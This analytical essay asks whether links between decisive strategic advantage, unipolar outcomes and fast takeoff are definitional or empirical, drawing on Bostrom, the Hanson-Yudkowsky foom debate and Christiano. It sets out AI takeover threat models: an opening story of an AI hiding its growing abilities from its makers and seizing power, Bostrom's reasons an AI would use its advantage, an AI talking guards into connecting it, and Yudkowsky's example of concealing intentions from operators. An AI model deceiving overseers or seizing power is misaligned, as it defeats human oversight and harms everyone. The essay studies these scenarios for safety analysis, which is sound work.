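# Decisive strategic advantage, unipolarity and fast takeoff: which links hold by definition and which are forecasts

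## The three terms, and how to tell a definition from a forecast

Decisive strategic advantage, unipolarity and fast takeoff are terms from the debate over how very capable AI would affect the distribution of power in the world. A decisive strategic advantage (DSA) is an advantage big enough to let its holder take over the world. A unipolar outcome is one in which a single actor ends up dominant. A fast takeoff is a very quick transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) defined the three separately and argued that they are connected. Scenarios of AI takeover often treat them as a single idea without arguing for the connections.

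A typical takeover story goes like this. A laboratory builds a system that is slightly better at AI research than its makers. The staff set it to improving itself on a Friday, and by Monday it is far better than any human at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. It hides this from its makers. Over the following weeks it earns money, rents computers, persuades a few people to do laboratory work for it and builds a weapon nobody can defend against. It then uses the weapon, or just lets governments know that it could, and from then on one machine decides everything that matters on Earth.

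The weekend is the fast takeoff, the weapon is the DSA, and the last sentence is the unipolar outcome. But a story only puts events in order, and a reader can easily mistake that order for implication. Suppose a second laboratory had started the same process on the same Friday, or the improvement had taken twelve years during which nobody else found the method, or the machine had built its weapon and never used it. Each version reads about as well as the original, and a reader can't tell from the story which of these changes would contradict the rest of it and which would just make it a different story. Bostrom has a similar takeover scenario, in which the AI improves itself, prepares in secret, then strikes. He openly sets it in a world where the machine does not yet have any equals, so in that scenario the absence of rivals is an assumption rather than a result of the fast takeoff.

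### What the words mean

In Bostrom's definition, a project has a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) when its advantages, in technology or anything else, are great enough for it to "achieve complete world domination". The holder of a DSA could be an AI system, the company that runs the system, a state, or several states acting together. The definition depends on what the holder could do, so a holder that never uses its advantage still has a DSA.

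A company whose models are two years ahead of everyone else's has a DSA only if that lead would let it overpower everybody, including armies. Whether a technology gives its owner a DSA also depends on the state of the world. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a topic page on the effective altruism movement's EA Forum, gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner rule the world in the year 1000 but might not do so now. The page also cautions that dominating the world may be much harder than threatening to destroy it, since a ruler may need to be safe from every present and future attack. The ability to wreck the whole planet, itself included, therefore does not by itself give a state a DSA.

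Bostrom uses a separate term, singleton, for the world order that might result. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can stop any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and has effective control over the main features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. The definition doesn't specify how a singleton comes about. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. But Bostrom lets almost anything count as an agency, so a singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. He thinks it could even be a moral code that everyone ends up following because its followers treat one another better than they treat outsiders. A singleton can contain any number of people and groups pursuing their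 own goals, as a liberal state does today.

In the same note, Bostrom proposes the singleton hypothesis, which holds that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He thinks it is more likely true than not. This is a forecast, so a reader can accept his definition of a singleton and still reject the hypothesis.

"Unipolar outcome" is harder to define because it has two senses. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes it as an outcome in which one superintelligence gets a DSA and uses it to set up a singleton. The phrase can also simply mean a world with one dominant actor. This plainer sense is better because it includes cases such as a world republic founded by treaty, which has a single authority even though no superintelligence conquered anybody. For Bostrom, the opposite is a multipolar outcome, in which several superintelligent agencies compete after the transition.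 More generally, a multipolar outcome is one in which several actors keep substantial power and none can impose its will on the rest.

In international relations, "unipolar" has a much weaker meaning than in this debate, and the difference causes confusion. *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*, by Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, gives the field's standard definition. A pole is a state that has an especially large share of the resources states use to get their way and excels in all of them: population and territory, natural resources, economy, military strength and competent institutions. A system is unipolar when one state's overall share clearly puts it in a class by itself. The paper's example is the United States after the Cold War, which accounted for 43 percent of the world's defence spending in 2009. The definition covers only material resources.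 The paper treats whether the strongest state gets what it wants as a separate question, and therefore distinguishes unipolarity from hegemony and empire.

Monteiro's definition of unipolarity in *Unrest Assured* excludes world domination. In a unipolar system, there is still no authority above the states, and the weaker ones keep a good deal of freedom to act. Some can even deter the strongest state, because they would have a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out attack. Monteiro puts every nuclear power in this group, including North Korea and Pakistan. If the strongest state could control how all the others behave abroad, he would call it a hegemon and the system would no longer be unipolar. His usage, from international relations, therefore differs from that in writing on AI, where "unipolar" means roughly that one actor rules the world.

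A state could also have a decisive strategic advantage in a world that is not unipolar. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and Bostrom thinks it may have had a decisive military advantage in those years, or been in a position to get one. Monteiro holds that the world had at least two comparable powers in the same years, because the Soviet Union had stronger conventional forces on the Eurasian landmass. Both descriptions can be right, because Bostrom is considering what one state might have been able to force on the others, while Monteiro is comparing their resources.

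That leaves takeoff. Bostrom's version begins when the most advanced machine matches an ordinary adult who has the information sources and technical aids of a developed country. It ends when a machine vastly exceeds the combined intellect of all humanity. He freezes both yardsticks at about their 2014 level, so that they do not creep upward as people get better tools. In a fast takeoff the passage from start to end lasts minutes, hours or days. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. (The list skips weeks. A chapter later Bostrom counts them as fast.)

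He chose these bands by what people could do in the time available. During a slow takeoff, governments could negotiate treaties, train experts and replace early safeguards with better ones. During a moderate takeoff, they could use existing institutions to deal with the new problem but would not have time to build new ones. During a fast takeoff, almost nothing would help except what people had prepared in advance, and possibly nobody would notice anything unusual until it was too late.

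Bostrom draws the takeoff as a single curve that plots the ability of the most advanced system against time. The steeper the curve, the faster the takeoff. A lead would be the gap between this curve and the runner-up's, which the figure doesn't show. The figure also omits the rest of the economy, and Bostrom notes beside it that the share of the world economy taking part in the takeoff is a related but distinct question. Other writers define takeoff differently, for instance by economic growth, and some include a lead in the definition.

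### The test

A link between two terms is definitional if it holds in every consistent scenario, and empirical if someone can describe a consistent scenario, however unlikely, in which it fails.

The claim that a bachelor is unmarried is true by definition. Anyone who describes a married bachelor is misusing one of the two words, so no survey could find one. The claim that a bachelor lives alone can be false, since a bachelor might have flatmates. It could still be a rule of thumb useful to a landlord if, say, nine in ten bachelors in her city lived alone, but she would have to count them to find that out.

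A scenario is consistent here as long as its words keep the same meanings throughout. The claim that no bachelor is two hundred years old is empirical, because a two-hundred-year-old bachelor is not a contradiction, yet the claim is almost certainly true. An empirical link can be just as certain. Someone who objects to a takeover story by describing how one step could fail has shown that the step needs evidence, but not whether that evidence exists.

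By definition, the holder of a DSA could take over the world. Whether it will is an empirical question, because a machine could have a DSA and never use it. Bostrom treats this question separately and gives reasons to think that an AI would be less hesitant than a human government. The claim that every singleton began with somebody's DSA is also empirical, because a singleton could instead be a world republic founded by treaty or a moral code that spread until everybody followed it.

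A third kind of link depends on an assumption, and it misleads people who don't notice the assumption. For example, the meaning of "bachelor" doesn't imply that a bachelor files his tax return alone, but the claim does follow if we add a rule that only married couples may file jointly. People who have always lived under that rule may never notice that they are using it, and the claim will seem as certain to them as the claim that bachelors are unmarried. If the legislature then lets registered partners file jointly, a bachelor with a registered partner can be an exception. Testing a link of this kind requires stating the assumption and checking whether it is true.

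A central step in the takeover story is that a machine far more intelligent than any human can defeat all its opponents. This follows provided that none of those opponents is a similar machine. If that condition is left unstated, readers will think the conclusion depends only on the machine's intelligence, when it depends just as much on the competition.

This category is easy to misuse, because any empirical link becomes certain under the right assumption, even if that assumption is just that the link holds. For example, bachelors must live alone if we assume that bachelors live alone. The label is useful only when the assumption is separate from the conclusion and someone could check it without already knowing the answer, as they could look up the tax rule. If the only assumption that would make the link certain is the conclusion reworded, the link is empirical.

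The test also gives different answers for different definitions. The *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms*, from the research group AI Impacts, defines a DSA as superiority that lets an agent "unilaterally control" things, whereas Bostrom's definition requires only the ability to achieve domination. The word "unilaterally" implies a single controller, so a reader who learned the term from the glossary may take it as true by definition that a DSA belongs to one party, while a reader of Bostrom would want an argument for that. The two readers differ over the definition, and neither is mistaken about the world. Monteiro remarks that his own definitions are not right or wrong and that readers should judge them by their usefulness, and the same applies to these.

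Building a forecast into a definition does not remove the need for evidence. Suppose a landlord defines "bachelor" as an unmarried man who lives alone. Her claim that bachelors live alone is now true by definition, but she still doesn't know how many of the unmarried men in her city want a one-room flat. That uncertainty is now about how many bachelors there are. Similarly, a writer can define a fast takeoff as one in which a single project leaves all the others behind. A fast takeoff then includes a lead by definition, but evidence that AI will improve quickly is no longer enough to show that a fast takeoff is coming.

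Two links still need to be classified as definitions or forecasts, and most of the story's force depends on them. The first is whether a DSA implies a single dominant actor. The definition is about being able to achieve "complete world domination", though domination itself certainly sounds like something only one party could have. The second is whether a fast takeoff implies a lead that no rival can close. Bostrom's drawing has only one curve, so it doesn't show a lead over a rival, though it can make the answer look obvious.

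## Bostrom's account: three separate terms joined by argument

Bostrom doesn't settle either link by definition. Chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* is about how quickly a takeoff would go. Chapter 5 opens with a question that he calls distinct but related, which is whether there will be one superintelligent power or many. Getting from a quick takeoff to a world with one ruler takes him three steps:

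1. If a takeoff is short compared with the time that separates one project from the next, probably only one project takes off at a time.
2. That project's lead may grow into a DSA.
3. The holder may use its DSA to form a singleton.

A reader can accept any of these and still reject the next.

### One takeoff at a time

Bostrom expects a short takeoff and gives his reasons in chapter 4. He treats the speed of improvement as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. He admits that the formula is only qualitative until someone works out how to measure both quantities.

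He thinks improvement might get easier around the human level. Enough computers may already exist to run a huge number of copies of the first human-level program. The program might also have a lot of reading to catch up on: a machine that reads as well as a ten-year-old, but far faster, could master the Library of Congress in a few weeks. (This works only if the machine didn't read the library on its way to human level, a condition that Bostrom states himself.)

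Bostrom also expects the effort to grow, at first because people put more money and researchers into a project that looks promising, and later because the system increasingly works on improving itself. Past a point he calls the crossover, most of the improvement comes from the system's own work, so every gain in ability adds to the effort behind the next gain.

He illustrates this with a small model in which *I* is the system's capability, *c* is the constant effort from outside, and recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. Before the crossover, capability grows at the rate *cI*, and Bostrom picks *c* so that it doubles every 18 months. The system's own effort equals *I*, which reaches *c* at the crossover, and from then on the rate is (*c* + *I*)*I*. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and just before 18 months after the crossover the system is a thousand times as capable as it was at the crossover.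 At 18 months the formula gives infinite capability, so, as Bostrom points out, its assumptions must fail before then. By his definitions, even this explosion is a moderate takeoff. He concludes that a fast or moderate takeoff looks more likely than a slow one, but he does not rule out a slow one.

The step from a short takeoff to one project taking off alone is partly arithmetic. If a takeoff lasts ten days and the runner-up is three months behind, the leader finishes about eleven weeks before the runner-up starts. That result follows by definition from the two lengths, but the lengths themselves need evidence. For the gaps between projects, Bostrom relies on past technology races, in which the runner-up was typically a few months to a few years behind. He concludes that two projects are highly unlikely to go through a fast takeoff at the same time, that a moderate takeoff could go either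 way, and that several projects would very probably overlap in a slow takeoff.

Bostrom makes this claim about *independent* projects, and it could fail if the projects aren't independent. If the same published paper or new generation of chips sets off the takeoff, several laboratories might start in the same week. A rival that steals the leader's program could start the next day. Bostrom argues, however, that the gaps can't disappear unless people deliberately coordinate. Some projects will have better staff or better luck. If one approach works better than another, a rival may need many months to switch to it, even if it is watching the leader closely.

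### From a lead to a DSA

A project that takes off alone might still be unable to overpower the world, and one that takes off alongside others might be able to. What matters for Bostrom is how many projects come out at the far end so close together that none of them has a DSA. (Whether two of them could each have one is a separate question.)

His main reason to expect a lead to widen is feedback. He compares two projects to cyclists climbing a steep hill, where the gap between them grows when the leader gets over the top and speeds down the other side. In his example, the leader has a six-month head start. Each project needs nine months to get from the human level to the crossover, and three more to reach strong superintelligence, which ends the takeoff. When the leader finishes, the follower is still three months short of the crossover. Bostrom says this would give the leader a DSA and an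 opportunity to disable its competitors and make its control permanent. Since the takeoff in this example lasts a year, a DSA does not require a fast takeoff on his account.

The small model from chapter 4 gives the same result. Suppose a second project follows exactly the same curve six months behind. When the leader reaches the crossover, it is about a quarter more capable than the follower. When the leader is a thousand times as capable as it was at the crossover, the follower is at just under four times the crossover level. The leader is then about 260 times as capable as the follower, although the lag is still six months.

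Both calculations assume that the follower learns nothing from the leader. In practice followers copy, and Bostrom counts imitation as a disadvantage for the leader, especially where legal protection for inventions is weak. The leader is also the obvious target for taxes, confiscation or a break-up under anti-monopoly law.

Bostrom doesn't think this headwind has to get stronger as the lead grows. A laboratory that falls too far back may no longer understand what the leader is doing, or may lack the machines to use it, much as a cyclist who falls too far back loses the shelter of the riders ahead. A leader far enough ahead might also be able to stop its secrets from leaking, or to sabotage its competitors.

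An AI might keep secrets better than a company does. Companies get less efficient as they grow, partly because their employees' goals differ from the company's, and some employees sell secrets or leave for a competitor. Bostrom suggests that the parts of an AI system need not have preferences of their own, in which case they could not be bribed or poached. The AI would have this advantage only once it runs its own project, because until then the project's human staff can still leak secrets.

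Governments could shrink a project's lead or take it over. Bostrom expects a state to nationalize any project on its territory that it thinks is close to a takeoff, in which case the lead survives under a new owner. A foreign state might steal the work, which would narrow the lead, or destroy the project. Governments can do this only if they notice the project, and in 2014 Bostrom saw no sign that intelligence agencies were looking very hard. He thought they might miss one altogether, since an ordinary software company could serve as a front and the subject might look like quackery to respectable scientists. Politicians might also ignore a correct warning.

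Countries could also pool their efforts in a joint project. If it were well funded and its rivals had to stay small and hidden, it would have a good chance of finishing first, and a coalition would then hold any DSA. Bostrom thinks this would be hard to arrange, since each member might prefer to work alone or fear that the others would use the shared results in a secret project. He recalls that Gorbachev didn't believe Reagan's 1986 offer to share American missile-defence technology with the Soviet Union, because the Americans weren't willing to share even their milking technology.

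By definition, a strong superintelligence vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity, but it could still be confined to an isolated computer. Bostrom therefore argues separately, in chapter 6, for the step from a large lead in intelligence to power over other people. He lists six abilities that would help a system in a struggle for power: improving its own intelligence, strategy, manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and earning money. A full superintelligence would excel at all of them, and one on an isolated computer might talk its guards into connecting it or find a security hole. He concludes that a project controlling the world's first superintelligence "would probably have a decisive strategic advantage". In his six-month example he leaves out the "probably" and says the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage. The hedged version is better, because this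 step is empirical. It fails if ideas spread faster than the leader improves, if a government steps in early, or if being far more intelligent than everybody else is not enough to defeat them.

### Objections from a reading group

KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarised chapter 5 for a LessWrong reading group, where much of the discussion was about whether a lead would become a DSA. Her post included a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argued that new technologies usually spread through the whole world or, in wartime, stay within a country or a coalition. A small group that is ahead will still do research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its technology makes up for its size. It will usually sell or lease the technology, because a technology is more useful when more people use it. Anyone who expects AI to give a small group a DSA therefore has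 to explain why AI would be an unusual technology.

Christiano thought the main difference Bostrom offered was a sudden jump in productivity. He estimated that a team with a billion dollars would need something like a 10,000-fold increase to outcompete the rest of the world, and he found this conceivable but unlikely. The required increase depends on the team's budget. Ten thousand times a billion dollars is ten trillion dollars, which a project with a hundred billion could reach with a hundredfold increase. So the objection is much stronger against "nine hackers in a basement", one of the possibilities Bostrom mentions, than against a nationalized project.

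A commenter called diegocaleiro replied that a project wouldn't need most of the world's output, because controlling a well-chosen part of it, such as the armies of the northern hemisphere, might be enough. A project could also steal, and if it stole faster than the world economy grew, it would eventually own most of what people produced.

Christiano answered that even a thousandfold increase would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought AI looked better suited to productive work than to war, so governments were more likely to seize a dominant firm's assets than the firm was to plunder everyone else. He allowed that an AI might do well in an all-out conflict if the world were completely unprepared, but he would be surprised if the world were still unprepared by the time human-level AI looked plausible. diegocaleiro then pointed to the Italian mafia, which runs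 legitimate businesses, controls part of the police and breaks up coordination in the rest. An AI could do the same to its opponents, making their combined size matter less.

Christiano described one way a small firm might win. If the world suddenly found that a single resource, such as the capacity to do AI research, mattered far more than anyone had thought, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could find itself with 90 percent. He didn't think this very likely, but he agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability would lead to a DSA, especially if they took most of the world by surprise. His objection is therefore largely to chapter 4, because he doubts that such a large jump will come. KatjaGrace observed that many people who doubt that one project will dictate the future do so for the same reason.

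Her own point holds even if the jump does come. An AI program could be so capable that all its copies together outdid the rest of humanity, but nobody would have a DSA if different people controlled different copies. She noted that control of a technology usually ends up divided like this. Whether that happens with AI depends partly on whether the leading project sells its AI or keeps it. She doubted that this would be much of a strategic decision, since one option would probably be obviously better at the time. She wrote that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have hoarded it in the hope of seizing power, although writing could reasonably have looked like a good way to do so.

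*Paths to singleton*, an essay on how an AI takeoff might end with one agent or several, describes the same choice in more detail. A project can keep its methods secret and still lose its lead by renting out its AI, because wealthy rivals can use that AI to build their own. Leaks have the same effect, since copying a method known to work can be quicker than finding a new one. But if most of a leader's progress is private and nobody else can buy it, the leader could at some point stop selling, use its AI only to improve itself, and pull far enough ahead to form a singleton. So evidence about what AI companies sell, and how soon after inventing it, bears on whether a lead becomes a DSA.

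KatjaGrace pointed out in the comments that most of a system's improvement before the crossover comes from outside it, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast during that time. If she is right, the leader in Bostrom's six-month example would spend the first nine months of its one-year takeoff while everyone else was also improving quickly. The example would still hold only if the follower closed less than half of the gap, because with Bostrom's numbers a follower less than three months behind reaches the crossover before the leader finishes.

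Another commenter, Larks, asked why a government that could see a rival's program would need months to switch to it, when it could run the program itself. pcm pointed out that Bostrom writes only of monitoring a rival closely, not of having its code, and Larks accepted this. Years later DanielFilan added that a project might take a while to conclude that its own approach would lose, and that the stolen code might suit only the leader's computers. These replies give reasons for a delay, but neither shows that it would last many months. Bostrom's lower limit on the gap between projects is therefore weakest where rivals are good at stealing software.

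SteveG doubted that any AI could be the only one, since somebody could always build another that survived in a quiet niche or left the planet. Sebastian_Hagen replied that the leading AI wouldn't have to be alone. It could watch the others and interfere only if one became too powerful, much as Bostrom lets a singleton contain any number of independent agents. This reply seems right, so we can't tell whether an AI has a DSA by counting how many AIs exist.

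TRIZ-Ingenieur imagined a hedge fund that secretly trains an AI to trade and to break into computers. In this scenario, competitors and regulators would notice the fund's profits long before the AI had learned to manipulate politicians or build a robot army, and the whole world would unite to switch it off. Nobody in the thread answered this directly. Bostrom would probably reply that a system good enough at improving its own intelligence can acquire whatever other skills it lacks. Whether it could do so before anyone noticed the profits depends on how fast the takeoff is.

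### From a DSA to a singleton

The definition of a DSA covers only what its holder could do, so Bostrom needs further reasons to think that a holder would use it. He starts with the obstacles that might stop a human organization, citing the American nuclear monopoly as an opportunity that the United States did not take, and asks whether each obstacle would also stop an AI.

People and governments usually want more resources only up to a point. Someone with savings won't bet all of them on a coin toss for twice as much, and a state won't normally risk all its territory for a ten percent chance of ten times the territory. An AI might value each additional resource as much as the last. Both bets break even on average, so such an AI would be indifferent to them and would take them if the odds were slightly better. That makes it more likely to attempt a risky takeover of the world.

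Humans also follow decision rules other than aiming for the best average result. Some stop once things are good enough. Others won't do certain things whatever the outcome, or act as they think a person in their position should. Bostrom says none of this has to apply to an artificial agent.

Uncertainty also holds people back, especially from untried and irreversible acts. Revolutions often succeed and then fail to produce what their leaders promised. A superintelligence might predict better than people can what would happen if it tried to take over.

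Conspirators have to worry that their allies will turn on them. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the other forty, thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out the other twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could shut out the other fifteen. Each of the original hundred may therefore prefer to leave the existing rules alone. Bostrom thinks an AI that is a single unified agent wouldn't have this problem.

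The last obstacle is the harm that conquest would do. Even a country with a nuclear monopoly would have done appalling harm by using its weapons to conquer the world. With enough technological superiority, conquest might do almost none. Bostrom imagines a nation that could disarm all the others at the press of a button without hurting anybody, or use a very good advertising campaign to persuade their populations to lay down their arms.

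These arguments differ in strength. Bostrom's points about appetite and rules show that an AI *need not* share human restraint. They don't show that any particular AI would lack it, which would depend on how its builders made it and what traits it acquired by accident. The argument about conspirators works only if the AI really is one agent, and it fails if different people control different copies, as in KatjaGrace's objection. The argument about cost is the strongest, but it isn't specific to machines, since a human government with a superintelligence could conquer at the same low cost. Bostrom concludes only that any future power with superintelligence is more likely to use a large enough advantage to form a singleton. This is an empirical claim, and it would fail if the holder were cautious, principled, or satisfied with what it had.

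Part of this step holds by definition if we assume that the holder acts as one agent. A holder that achieves complete world domination and keeps it is then the single decision-making agency at the highest level. Without that assumption the conclusion doesn't follow, because a coalition of states could use a DSA to conquer the world and then quarrel over it, leaving no singleton.

### Singletons without a DSA

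A singleton doesn't require a decisive strategic advantage either. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom describes several other ways one could arise, including by agreement, as with a democratic world republic. Support for a single authority could grow gradually if people came to think that nothing else would stop arms races or a wasteful scramble to colonize space. He thinks a disaster could speed this up, and notes that the League of Nations and the United Nations each grew out of a world war.

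A singleton could also form because values converge. If every sufficiently advanced culture came to accept fundamentally the same goals, Bostrom would count those cultures and their shared values as one agency, even if nobody gave orders.

His account of the moral code depends on more conditions. Because its followers favour one another, everybody else has an interest in joining once enough people follow the code and can check on and punish those who cheat. If the code is also specific enough to make the whole world act towards common goals, the result is a singleton. Each of these conditions could fail. A vague code, for example, might spread to everybody without coordinating their actions. But none of the conditions requires a superior weapon or a lead in any technology.

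The 2005 note is also more cautious than many takeover stories about what happens after somebody pulls ahead. Bostrom writes that a singleton is "a plausible outcome" of many scenarios in which a single agency gains a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom). The leader *could* use its superiority to stop others from catching up, and in *Superintelligence* (2014) he adds reasons to think that it would.

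The note also allows for a singleton that forms before the breakthrough. Bostrom suggests that a singleton set up in advance might share the benefits of superintelligence more equally than a winner would. A takeoff in such a world could be arbitrarily fast without bringing a new ruler to power, as long as the singleton kept control of the technology. The singleton would arguably have a DSA, since by definition it can stop any threat to its supremacy. But it would have gained the DSA by becoming a singleton, whereas in the takeover story the DSA comes first.

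## Which definitions of takeoff already contain a lead

Bostrom's definition of takeoff doesn't include a lead, so he has to argue that a short takeoff would produce one. In an older usage that is still common, a "hard takeoff", or "foom", means one AI system quickly pulling ahead of the rest of the world, so anyone who forecasts a foom is forecasting both a fast takeoff and a lead.

One can test whether a definition of takeoff includes a lead by imagining ten rival projects that take off in step, with none ever more than a day ahead of another. If the definition still applies, it doesn't include a lead over rivals, and any lead must come from a separate claim. Otherwise, the lead is part of the definition.

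### Yudkowsky and Hanson on foom

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) reprints the blog posts in which Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who worried that a self-improving machine would take over the world, argued about foom in late 2008. On 1 December, Yudkowsky claimed that AI development would probably bring "a fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours rather than years or decades. By "foom" he meant that the system would become far smarter than anything else around and could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades.

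Ten systems growing smarter in step would not be a foom, because the increase would not be local and none of the ten would be far smarter than anything else around. Yudkowsky put "local" in the definition but did not think this settled whether the increase would be local. He remarked that most people who rejected his scenario rejected "fast", whereas Hanson rejected "local", and he set out to defend both.

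Yudkowsky's argument for a fast takeoff starts from the fact that human brains have stayed roughly the same while human knowledge has grown. He compared this to an investor who spends the interest on a bond every year. An AI that rewrote its own algorithms would be like an investor who reinvests the interest, because each improvement would add to its ability to make the next one. He expected such a loop either to fizzle out or to run away. The early program Eurisko improved some of its own rules of thumb, used those to make a few more improvements, and then fizzled out. An AI would keep improving at a pace comfortable for humans only if its returns diminished at exactly the right rate, which he thought very unlikely.

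*Hard Takeoff* (Yudkowsky, 2008), posted the next day, adds other ways progress could jump. In one example, an AI would need fifty years to make its planned changes. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, and the extra hardware sets off rapid growth.

Nearly all of this would apply equally well to ten systems at once. The stolen computers are an exception, since ten AIs can't all take the same ones. Yudkowsky had also pointed out in an earlier comment that an AI that took them could defend them against other AIs. He made his main argument for locality in a third post, on 3 December.

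Yudkowsky argued that AI systems would find it hard to share what they learn. If two copies of the same program each see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of an apple and builds further thoughts on it, so their thoughts are in effect written in different languages. Programs with different designs would have even more trouble. He observed that AI developers in 2008 did not buy ready-made learned content for their programs because they found it easier to start from shared data and do the learning again. He thought improvements to a system's code would be just as hard to trade, so a system's gains, and any further gains they led to, would stay inside it.

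Yudkowsky's argument for locality depends on facts about software, and some of them have changed. Developers now routinely download a trained model and build on it, which is close to the trade he said did not happen. This weakens his argument for locality but does not affect his argument for speed.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which plans to use its tools to improve its tools. It keeps the gains to itself until its costs are so low that it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries. He thought the nearest real case was the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. Engelbart understood by 1962 that computers would be unusually good at helping people make better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team dispersed after displacing hardly anybody. Hanson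 thought this was because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of makers and users. Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's tools had done too little to improve his team's own ability, and that this kind of feedback had let human brains take over.

Hanson also listed the conditions that determine how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap tends to be larger if early wins make later wins easier, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices instead of many small ones. It tends to be smaller if information leaks, or if competitors share standards or buy parts from one another. Yudkowsky thought the post's title should have mentioned local and global takeoff. He also objected to a sentence that called an innovation "unfriendly" if it let one competitor dominate the rest, because he used that word for a machine's values and behaviour. Once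 Hanson had reworded the sentence, Yudkowsky agreed with every factor on the list and added some of his own. So both treated locality, meaning how far ahead the leader gets, as an empirical question about the industry.

Hanson expected very fast growth too. He wrote that historical trends suggested watching for a transition, within the next century, to a world growth rate 100 or 1,000 times higher. If the economy doubles every sixteen years now, it would then double about every two months or every six days. Yudkowsky described Hanson's future as one where the economy doubles every month.

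Hanson wrote on 7 December that "the real sticking point seems to be locality". He imagined a large community of developers who share standards and whose systems improve mostly by accumulating many small, separate pieces of content. The whole AI industry might then grow very quickly, but one project would struggle to get vastly ahead of the others. It could do so only if a system's architecture mattered a great deal and the project found many deep insights about it in a row. Even twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness, a millionfold gain in all, seemed to him nowhere near enough.

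They also disagreed about speed. Hanson thought that Yudkowsky's local growth rate was much faster than anything history suggested, and that a feedback loop has to be very strong to outpace everything that slows it down. On 8 December, Yudkowsky suspected that the disagreement was really about minds. He thought Hanson's models were full of workers much like humans, only cheaper, and ignored what would happen if somebody made a mind bigger, faster or better designed. Even if Yudkowsky had granted Hanson his monthly doubling, they would have gone on arguing about whether one project would pull far ahead of the rest. Issawiki's *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* quotes a later remark by Hanson that he had never disputed that an economy based on AI would grow faster than ours, and that the issue was how fast one AI system would grow relative to the rest of the world.

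Yudkowsky considered the scenario he thought Hanson believed in, while warning that he might have misunderstood it. In this "collective foom", many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills and improve together, and the benefits spread through the world economy. He thought it unlikely, but expected humans to lose even if it happened, because the AIs could adopt one another's improvements and humans, like a country that no one can invest in, could not. He later told Hanson that it was much easier to argue that AIs wouldn't zoom ahead of each other than that they wouldn't zoom ahead of humans. Hanson replied that the AIs would need institutions to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would threaten those institutions.

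A collective foom would leave humans as far behind as Yudkowsky's local foom would, but only the local foom would give a single system a lead over other AIs.

Later writers kept "local" in the definition. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a hard takeoff as a fast, abrupt and local increase in capability, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review of whose predictions had done better, defines foom as "rapid and localized". Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, reproduces a passage from Hanson's book about a "local" intelligence explosion, in which one AI system and a small team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale. Hanson's wording is clearer because "local" is a separate adjective, which leaves open the possibility of an intelligence explosion that is not local.

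### Ten rivals in step

Bostrom's definition of takeoff requires a lead over humans but not over other machines, so it would still apply if ten projects all reached superintelligence in the same week.

Under Paul Christiano's definition, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) quote and debate, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. A four-year doubling takes growth of about 19 percent a year, compared with the 3 percent Christiano takes as the starting point. In a fast takeoff, output doubles within one year before it has completed a four-year doubling. Neither definition requires one project to lead, because world output is the total of what everyone produces, so ten equal projects could meet either definition, as could one project alone.

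Christiano also thinks that in a fast takeoff, growth would go from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30, and whoever builds artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have a decisive strategic advantage. His definition of a fast takeoff doesn't require that advantage. If ten laboratories built AGI in the same week and growth jumped to 3,000 percent, the takeoff would be fast by his definition, but none of the ten would be ahead.

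In the same discussion, Yudkowsky objected that this was not his scenario. He expects growth to stay at around 5 percent until everybody suddenly dies. He would agree that no four-year doubling comes first, provided that an AI consuming the solar system over a few days counts as output doubling. In his example, an AI that can hide 95 percent of what its actions mean from its operators does nothing because it would still get caught, while a slightly better AI that can hide everything strikes. The difference between them would not show up in the economy. If he is right, world output is a poor warning signal and would not show which project was about to win.

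Christiano's reason to doubt that one project would win after a slow takeoff is a separate argument about rivals. As Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* reconstructs it, the runners-up will have AI almost as good as the winner's, so they can fight back to some extent, and they will soon reach the winner's current level. The page adds that even Christiano would probably expect a single winner if one self-improving AI appeared in today's world, where nothing similar exists. If so, his conclusion depends more on the presence of nearly equal rivals than on the speed of growth.

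Katja Grace says a technology makes a discontinuous jump when it gets well above what people would have predicted from past progress, and she measures the jump by how many years of ordinary progress it skips. Ten projects that all adopted a newly published method could make such a jump in the same month without any gaining a lead. If only one project had the method, it would be ahead by the size of the jump, but only for as long as the others stayed on the old trend.

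Issawiki's *Comparison* uses "discontinuity" differently, to mean that one project suddenly has much more advanced AI than everyone else combined. Ten projects advancing in step can't meet that definition. The page also puts "decisive strategic advantage" and "unipolar outcome" in a single column. It lists Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, as expecting such an advantage without a discontinuity, with a note beneath that the combination is "a little weird". That combination is weird only if a discontinuity includes a lead by definition. In Grace's sense of the word, a project could gain a decisive strategic advantage without a discontinuity by staying ahead on a smooth trend.

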